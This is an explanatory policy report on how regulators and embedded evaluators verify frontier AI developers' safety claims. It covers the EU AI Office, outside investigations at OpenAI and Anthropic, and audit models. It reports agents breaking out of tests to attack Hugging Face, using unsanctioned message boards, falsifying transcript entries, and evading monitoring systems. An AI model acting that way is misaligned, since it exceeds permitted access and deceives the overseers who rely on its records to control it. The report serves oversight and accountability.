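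An office can usually act, without checking first, on a developer's admission that an agent broke into another company, as it can on other reports that hurt the developer. It should save its checks for reports that nothing went wrong or that the company has fixed the problem. But even an admission can serve the company's interests. The Next Web relays one journalist's suspicion that OpenAI benefits from telling people how alarmingly good its unreleased models are at hacking.

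Checking a sample would also be far more practical in AI than in food. An office that receives 50 incident reports a year could choose 10 at random and compare them with the underlying records. If 12 of the 50 were misleading, the sample would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification in either the Californian or the New York law, though California's new auditors might eventually do some of this checking. The auditors would need records from outside the company wherever possible, because after the Hugging Face breach even an honest developer would have relied on logs that its own agents had partly faked.

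## What the public oversight bodies have done so far

Officials outside a company need either legal power or voluntary cooperation to collect its records. The EU's AI Office has had that power since 2 August 2026, while the UK institute and CAISI still depend on voluntary cooperation. In its first four months with the new powers, the AI Office mostly asked questions. By early December, it had announced no breaches or fines, and no model evaluation under those powers had become public.

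### The AI Office's powers, in order of use

The AI Office alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so a developer can't seek a more lenient regulator in another member state. In its guidance on the new powers, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The office began these dialogues in 2025, when developers' duties took effect.

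One of those duties requires a provider to notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. This eases the problem Kwon and Casper describe, that a regulator can't ask about a model it has never heard of, but the office still relies on the provider to send the notice.

The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. The office can demand documents and anything else it needs to judge whether a provider complies. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, according to Mondaq. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises a separate regulation, in force since 10 August, which covers how these evaluations work, how the Commission appoints independent experts and how it runs proceedings that may end in a fine.

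Under that regulation, when the Commission orders access to a model, it must specify the technical means and the time limit, and it may also set minimum speeds, according to the text on EUR-Lex. Without a minimum speed, a developer could grant access but make it too slow to use. For example, testers would need 30,000 runs without misbehaviour to conclude that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in 10,000 runs. At one run a minute, that would take three weeks. With 20 runs at a time, it would take about a day.

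After an evaluation, the office can require a provider to reduce a risk, and in extreme cases it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with sales of €50 million could in theory be fined 30 per cent of a year's sales, a much larger share than OpenAI or Google could be fined.

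The powers are weaker for claims about a company's procedures, where interviews and visits would help most. Mondaq describes interviews and inspections of premises for AI systems (products such as a chatbot built by the developer of the underlying model) but not for the models themselves. An official who doubts that a developer ran a safety test on a model may therefore have to rely on documents.

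### What a false answer costs

The Commission can ask for information through a simple request or a formal decision. For AI systems, according to Mondaq, companies don't have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine them for an incorrect or misleading answer. If it asks by decision, it can also fine them for an incomplete answer.

The position for models is less clear. The European Commission's *Article 91* page says that the provider must supply the information requested, and that the request must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Its *Article 101* page also lists a fine for failing to comply with a request. In practice, a company that doesn't reply appears to risk a fine only after the Commission has sent a second request, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an interview with Henna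 Virkkunen.

A developer with something to hide is therefore better off staying silent at first than lying. The office may eventually learn the truth through its request, but the request also gives the developer time.

A false answer carries the same maximum fine as a breach of the Act's other rules, 3 per cent of turnover. For the company with a €30 billion turnover in the earlier example, that is €900 million. The Commission would have to show that the answer was false and that the company was at least negligent, but not that the model was dangerous. This lets a small office make false claims riskier for developers without doing much work itself. It can take a claim in a system card, such as that the company ran a particular test before release, and formally ask the company whether it is true. If the claim is false, repeating it exposes the company to the fine. But the office still has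 to find evidence that the answer is false, and a request to the developer will not by itself produce any from outside the company.

### The first requests

The office most likely sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the office, and he quotes the letters' title, "Simple request for information". Mondaq dates them to 29 August, which can't be right because Virkkunen told Euractiv about them on 26 August. A Commission spokesman confirmed them the same day to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*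 (2026) mentions.

Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. Virkkunen said that these did not go to every provider, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. She told Euractiv that they covered four subjects:

- how developers protect their models, physically and against hackers, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them
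- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The office can verify answers on some of these subjects more easily than others. Outside evaluators know what access they had and what they recommended, so they can confirm or deny a developer's account without a new test of the model. Two or three phone calls might be enough, if the evaluators' contracts allow them to talk. Most of the evidence about monitoring is in the developer's records. To verify security against theft, the office would need experts to inspect or attack the company's defences.

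The other questions, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal enquiries. Anybody can check in a few minutes whether a company has published a summary, but checking its accuracy is far harder because only the developer has the full data. The questions may lead companies to publish more without making what they publish more reliable.

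The Commission has not named the recipients, but Borak reports that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had been recipients. The two groups probably overlapped, since Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

### From questions to a formal investigation

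The Commission began its inquiry into the summer's break-ins before it had the power to demand answers. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed it in July, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. California's law required no such report, so the EU's wider definition of a serious incident may already have brought in information that California did not get.

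| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI's agents begin the attack on Hugging Face |
| 31 July | Commission officials confirm talks with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 2 August | The AI Office's formal powers take effect |
| 24 August | The office sends its first requests, probably on this date |
| 9 October | Virkkunen convenes the office's scientific panel |
| By 14 October | The office asks OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
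| 24 November | The Commission receives their replies |
| Early December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings are planned |

The office sent the October requests because it found the companies' voluntary answers insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German article based on Euronews' reporting. The office asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected organisations in the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. The French technology site KultureGeek reports these questions and the date of the replies in *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* confirms the October requests and the question about European organisations.

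The number of incidents is the hardest of these answers to verify. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic went through more than 140,000 evaluation runs to find its three break-ins. If the AI Office drew 1,000 of those runs at random, it would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding any of the three. For a 95 per cent chance, it would have to read about 88,000. Random checks work well for common problems but are impractical for events this rare. The office could instead ask how Anthropic searched, repeat the search on the stored logs and add its own search terms.

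OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack is easier to check because Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. This gives the Commission a detailed record that OpenAI does not control.

According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not be a finding, because the companies could still see the file and respond in writing to any preliminary findings.

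The Commission got formal answers about the attack roughly four and a half months after it began. In that time, OpenAI announced a newer model, Astra. This pace may be reasonable for deciding on a fine, but it is too slow for deciding whether a model is safe to keep running.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The companies may have a good legal defence, because the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies when it reported the October requests, and Hardwareluxx reports that legal experts think it does not.

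A Commission official disagrees, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official accepts that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but says the Act begins to apply if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face. This probably explains why the Commission asked whether the incidents had affected European organisations.

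The Commission could also argue that the developers failed to assess risk properly during their internal research, as Bloomberg's sources describe the possible breach. KultureGeek cites Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from developing them. This argument seems the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on where the victims were. It would also cover more cases, since a company could breach this duty even if no agent had escaped.

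The answer matters for claims about internal use. If the official's reading prevails and the courts go no further, the office could demand an explanation after a model has broken out but might have little authority over one behaving normally inside the company. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a developer could contest that power over a model it never intends to sell. Punto Informatico expects the Commission's broad reading to lead to the first court cases under these rules.

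### How the office borrows capacity

The AI Office's supervisory unit has about 36 people, so the office uses outsiders for part of its work. The largest group is the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the office and the national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Punto Informatico reports that the October requests followed the panel's advice.

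The 60-member panel adds less capacity than 60 more staff would. If each member gave the office ten days a year, an invented figure, they would contribute 600 days in total, less than the work of three full-time employees. The panel is more useful for expertise that the office rarely needs and could not afford to keep on staff, such as knowledge of one kind of biological weapon. The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser to support its work on testing.

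The office can hire contractors to do the testing. According to the European Commission, it has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including one lot for evaluating agents. Money does not fully solve the problem, because Christoph considers the pool of independent evaluators who can assess frontier models even smaller than the office's own unit. Some of these evaluators may also want work from the developers.

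etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it won't have to rely only on providers' statements. The Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this in September but would not say which models or versions it would test. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also provides some help. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the AI Office could demand access to anything.

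Companies that build products on a developer's model can also help check the developer's claims. They have a legal right to complain to the AI Office about the developer, and Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint can give the office grounds to send a request for information. These companies run the model thousands of times a day on real work, so they may notice a change or a false technical description before an official does. But they depend on the developer for their product, so some will hesitate to complain.

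The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also saves the office from having to work out from scratch what each company should be doing. Signatories agree to assess their risks, bring in outside evaluators and report incidents by a common method. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A provider that refuses has to show that it complies in some other way, and officials have to assess its method individually. The code mainly makes review easier, since signatories still produce most of the evidence themselves.

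### Institutes that test by agreement

The UK institute and CAISI have published much more testing than the AI Office, although neither can order a developer to hand over a model. Their agreements with developers can give them better access than customers get. For example, developers gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards.

CAISI's clearest disagreement with a developer was over how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged behind American models. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's agreement to run the test that led to this disagreement. It had downloaded the model, so DeepSeek could not limit the testing time, see the questions or withdraw access. The same was true of Z.ai when CAISI tested its GLM-5.2 model.

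SPAR's comparison found no significant difference between Chinese and American developers, which is evidence against the explanation that Chinese developers exaggerate more. The terms of access are probably part of the explanation, because an institute that wants to test a company's next model has a reason to settle disagreements about the current one in private.

The UK institute's private work can still improve a developer's claims before the public sees them. When the institute finds a way round a model's safeguards before release, the developer can repair the safeguards and describe the problem in its system card, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. But readers learn about the finding from the company that the institute tested, and they can't tell what an earlier draft claimed or whether the company left anything out.

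Evaluators often have too little time as well. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. An institute that depends on an invitation can ask for longer, but it can't insist. The AI Office can set the time limit in its decision, which may be one of the most useful differences between the two systems once it uses the power.

The White House's voluntary safety pact gives American officials less help in verifying developers' claims than these testing agreements do. By November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the pact, so neither companies nor officials knew what evidence companies would have to produce.

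### Which companies and risks to check first

The AI Office has to decide how widely to use its powers. Christoph reports that providers are watching whether it will send information requests routinely or only in exceptional cases. Before the powers took effect, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the office was likely to begin with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security.

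Asking many companies for documents takes fairly little staff time. If an official needs two days to read each reply and write back, handling replies from 30 companies takes 60 working days, less than the 80 estimated earlier for a thorough evaluation of one model. The copyright requests therefore need not have taken staff away from safety work.

Evaluating models for many kinds of risk takes many more staff. The Commission's list of large-scale risks includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. If each of these five areas needed its own 80-day evaluation, testing one model from each of eight developers would take 3,200 working days, or 14 to 15 full-time staff for a year. Testing for only one area would take about three staff.

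The office has good reason to start with loss of control and hacking at the leading developers, because harm has already happened in those areas and the victims have evidence. Each year it could add one or two other areas, chosen at random, so that developers don't neglect them.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have received the October requests, although Virkkunen's speech to the scientific panel also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic may well have been the most serious, and both companies had described theirs in public. If the Commission pursues only the companies that disclose the most, others will learn to disclose less. The Commission could reduce this effect by asking every leading developer the same question about how many incidents it has had, which would also let officials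 compare the answers.

American politics may also influence the choice. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that the planned proceedings could increase the tension. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment. The August requests went to companies on three continents, which is evidence against the accusation, but both companies facing proceedings are American. Because the Commission keeps the list of recipients secret, it can't easily show that it asked European and Chinese companies the same questions.

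### How to read a record without findings

Outsiders can infer very little about developers' honesty from the absence of fines. The table shows how often the office in the earlier invented example, which runs two random audits a year that each miss half of all false claims, would find nothing in a year.

| Developers making a false claim | Chance of a year with no finding |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
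| 1 of 8 | 88% |
| 2 of 8 | 76% |
| 4 of 8 | 55% |
| All 8 | 25% |

Even if half the industry were lying, the office would more likely than not find nothing in its first year. The AI Office's actual record covers less than a year and includes no published audit. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the AI Office's requests as only a preliminary step before a possible investigation.

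The Commission has also not published how many companies answered the August requests, missed the deadline or sent incomplete replies, so a company could have refused without the public knowing. Refusals to the UK institute and CAISI can go unreported too, because a developer that declines to submit a model breaks no rule and has no duty to announce it.

The Commission could publish totals without naming companies or revealing trade secrets. It could report how many requests it sent, how many complete answers it received, and how many of those answers it checked against evidence from outside the company. The number checked would be the most informative, because the Commission would also find no false answers if it checked none. If it checked 30 answers chosen at random and found none of them false, the true share of false answers would probably be below 10 per cent, provided its checks were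 reliable.

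## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works on the developer's premises and in its systems and can ask for a missing file the same day, whereas an official who sends the developer questions sees only the records it sends back. Three researchers worked as embedded evaluators at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Their account shows how much a few people can find out when the company holds nearly all the evidence.

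### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported both their findings and the terms they worked under. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. Both organizations are non-profits that work on AI safety. On 29 July the three agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged them. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

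The three investigators planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, so they spent six days there in total, or 18 person-days. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

They established that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the board when they should have been isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test had also contributed, because by its creators' estimate 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be solved in the way the instructions require.

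The account is most useful to an oversight body where it shows how the team discovered that it was missing data. On the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 messages from the board at random and found that 15 were about the attack, but they could find the agents that wrote only three of them. OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and found six. In a larger sample of its own, OpenAI traced only a quarter of the messages to the 285 transcripts.

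OpenAI supplied a much fuller set of transcripts for the third visit. The same kind of check showed that the agents in that set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. An office could copy this method with little effort by asking for two records of the same events and checking whether the entries in one appear in the other. It would catch an incomplete record, but not a developer that had edited both. The investigators had little evidence from outside OpenAI, although Hugging Face's statement that it cut off the agents on 13 July agreed with the transcripts.

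### Using the developer's model to investigate the developer

Three people could not have read all this material. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and reading one million tokens (about 750,000 English words) at 250 words a minute would take a person 50 hours. So the team had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise the transcripts, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also raised the speed limit on this work tenfold between the first visit and the third. The European Commission can set a minimum speed when it orders access, but these investigators had to ask for one.

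The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages, again too many for the team to check in full. Wijk and colleagues noticed some errors only after a while. One agent had left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have made the agents' conduct look more innocent than it was.

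Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. The team saw no sign that Sol lied in its analysis, but was not confident that they would have noticed if it had. An office in this position could have another developer's model analyse a sample of the same transcripts, and have people read the cases where the two models disagree. People would also have to read some cases where the models agree, because both could make the same mistake. If OpenAI refused to show its transcripts to a competitor's model, the office could run an open-weight model on OpenAI's premises.

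The team could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. Some of the evidence was also unreliable, because the agents had falsified entries in at least 7 per cent of the transcripts. The ones the team found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

### What OpenAI kept out of scope

OpenAI limited the team's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and continued to compromise the company's systems after 13 July, but the team could not investigate either matter. It also had no mandate to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion had spread, how well the company had investigated it, or whether the planned repairs were adequate. The team did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident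 before publication and had no mandate to confirm it.

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, while their private report contained more than 100. The published report opens with a statement that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The team also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The team took no fee, but it acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced its judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

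Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concludes that the study was incomplete, citing the short visits and the reliance on AI agents. It argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of its scope. Wijk and colleagues write that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent", noting that OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, answered their questions openly and supplied more data on request.

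Both sides have a point, because the critics mostly object to the scope and the investigators mostly praise the access. The answers to the seven questions seem credible. The team tested whether its data were complete, said publicly when they were not, and reached conclusions unfavourable to OpenAI. But OpenAI decided which dates and subjects the team could examine, and left out claims about safeguards and repairs, which a regulator would most want to check. The team's worry about deterring developers also shows that evaluators who take no fee still depend on the company for their next invitation.

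The terms of an outside evaluation can differ even within one company. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a second exercise at OpenAI, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and in this case the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

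### The promises of September and the dispute over publication

On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. According to Reuters, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

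Evaluators soon set out their terms in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for full editorial control and for several evaluation organisations at each company. They also said that an evaluator should not belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with it or accept payment that depends on the findings. Under their terms, an evaluator should disclose its methods, its access and the broader terms of the work.

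Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator before the two had agreed on what Faculty could see and how it would report. A consultancy of Accenture's size may well do other work for AI developers, so Anthropic should say publicly whether Faculty meets the letter's condition on other business.

In October, Reuters reported that both developers had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would make evaluators harder to find in a field this small. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time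 on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can say whether it made major redactions.

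OpenAI's position is better for readers than Anthropic's rule for new firms, under which a company could block an unwelcome report altogether. But redaction can also hide a lot, because the details that reveal a trade secret may also show how dangerous a model is. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### What the evaluators had obtained by the end of November

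Anthropic moved first. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company said it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and had started talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic's rival had attacked Hugging Face, so Hugging Face would at least have a strong reason to look closely.

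On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on reports of their terms in Mother Jones, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Evaluator | Subject at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
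| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward); a second study of monitoring is planned | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

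Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI than an outside check. Mowshowitz also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The other three are freer to contradict OpenAI.

Apollo's assignment comes closest to verification as an oversight body would understand it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. At OpenAI it will test four:

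- Training did not reward models for subverting their developer.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

One clear counterexample would refute the third claim, but to confirm it, Apollo would need complete records of internal use and a reliable way to search them.

Under Apollo's rules on interviews, if an engineer tells the team that OpenAI skipped a safety test, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, which they could not learn from the summary of the monitoring exercise.

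Many researchers think the programme falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list.

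Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as voluntary work with credible partners, but says that they do not provide the employee-level access Altman pledged. He is right on the published terms, because evaluators need permission to talk to staff and few employees need permission to talk to a colleague. The restriction matters most for claims about procedures, because documents show what a company meant to do, and evaluators often need to talk to staff to find out whether the company did it.

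### Levels of assurance

Readers of these evaluations need to know how much the evaluators took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. Unlike Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AALs cover the whole company as well as its models.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors still take on trust | Rough cost | When feasible |
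|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, records of tests and decisions, interviews across departments | That the company is not actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are typical | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
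| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works as intended | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; records that reveal tampering, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections | Very little, apart from unknown methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

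Auditors at the two lower levels can find mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to expose deliberate fraud. An AAL-2 auditor might discover that a company had picked its most flattering test results, but could miss a hidden training run. Only at AAL-3 would auditors expect to catch most concealment, and the paper describes that level as very difficult to achieve today. An inspector who assumes that developers will lie when it benefits them therefore can't yet get an audit suited to that assumption.

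The August investigation does not fit neatly into this scheme. It was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, but the investigators saw raw internal records that an AAL-1 auditor would not normally see. Apollo's four months are long enough for AAL-2, but an AAL-2 auditor would also examine how the wider company makes decisions.

METR's assessment at OpenAI risks what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls "portfolio blindness", in which an audit is right about one system but misses a more dangerous one elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is a sensible place to start, but a good result there would provide little evidence about the company's other models.

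The cost estimates are very uncertain, but costs on this scale would matter to a small office. One AAL-2 audit a year at each of eight developers would cost at least $8 million, or four fifths of CAISI's budget. The August investigation used $400,000 of computing in six days, as much as some entire AAL-1 audits would cost. People at METR, Apollo and Transluce contributed to the paper, and their organisations could benefit from demand for the audits it recommends. However, the paper acknowledges how little the cheaper levels can detect.

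### Funding AI audits

Philanthropy and the developers provide most of the money for AI evaluation today, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. In other industries, auditors may have to limit their income from any one client to 10 or 15 per cent of their total. An AI auditor whose only clients were the eight developers, all paying equal fees, would get 12.5 per cent of its income from each, which is above the 10 per cent limit. With four clients, the share would be 25 per cent.

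The paper discusses having insurers, business customers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy pay for audits, but recommends none of these options because there is little evidence on how well they work. It does say that at AAL-3 the money must come from someone other than the audited company. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate results, but only for losses they would have to cover, and the worst AI accidents could cost far more than any policy pays out.

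A levy looks more promising for safety audits. For a company with sales of $30 billion, a $1 million audit would cost about 0.003 per cent of sales. But the Gujarat trial suggests that the office running the fund should also assign the auditors and repeat some of their work.

Independence depends on more than money. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) examines Anthropic's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. A bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for its pay. It can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product or demand more capital. An embedded evaluator with a desk and a right to publish has none of these powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing any such arrangement by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension.

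One proposal would place a team inside each developer, paid from a pool to which all the developers contribute. The team could stop a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set size or letting agents operate outside a test environment. Developers could first agree to this by contract, as New York's banks did when their clearing house examined and sometimes expelled members, but the arrangement would eventually need a law. The proposal is untested in AI, and a developer has little reason to give up the power to start its own training runs unless its competitors do the same. Its strongest point is its graduated set of milder measures, which a supervisor could use often without stopping a company's work.

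Even strong powers don't help if a regulator doesn't use them. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the most drastic one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### Private regulators and the risk of capture

Under some proposals, private organisations would do most of the checking and government would supervise them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers choose to join a private body authorised by the government. The body would check that each developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. This protection would not obviously cover a case like the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's own agents did the damage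 during a test.

Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly to AI, while several private bodies could try different methods and compete on cost and technique. These bodies would oversee whole companies, including models used only internally, so they would not have to redefine "model" each time the technology changed. This would suit a small public office, which could supervise a few private bodies instead of inspecting every developer. Legal protection would give developers a reason to join voluntarily.

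The main danger is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the company it oversees. If developers can choose among several bodies, the most lenient one may attract the most members. Ball includes safeguards against this and would have the government oversee the bodies. But officials would themselves need to check some of the developers to notice that a body had become lenient. If they lack the staff for that, they will see only the body's approvals and won't be able to tell whether its checks were careful.

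Rosenbacke and colleagues cite two failures of this kind. Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts. America's aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. In both cases official checks existed, but the people doing them depended on the company. A private body funded by developers' fees would depend on developers too, even if its staff were honest.

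| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The August investigation | OpenAI and the evaluators, by agreement | No fee; OpenAI gave computing credits | OpenAI, by ending access |
| White House accord | The company | Not specified | Not specified |
| Model evaluations under the EU's AI Act | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission |
| Ball's private bodies | The developer, from those the government has authorised | Probably the developer | The developer, by leaving; the government, by withdrawing authorisation |
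| Rosenbacke and colleagues' supervisor | Someone other than the developer | A pool funded by all participating developers | Not the developer |

The White House accord, a voluntary safety pact from September, gives the public the least. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but Reuters notes that the one-page text does not say how the reviews should work. OpenAI cites the accord in support of its November agreements. Because the accord sets no minimum for access or publication, those agreements could satisfy it and still fall short of what Altman had promised.

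California's new standards for outside auditors could exclude unqualified or openly conflicted firms. But certification alone did not stop Gujarat's auditors from filing false readings. Standards work better when someone other than the developer appoints the auditor.

### What a public body still has to do

A small office can leave most of the testing to embedded evaluators, but it should not let the developer set the scope, as happened in August. The office could write a short list of questions that every evaluation must answer, including whether safeguards worked and whether earlier repairs hold. Evaluators could add their own questions as they learn more.

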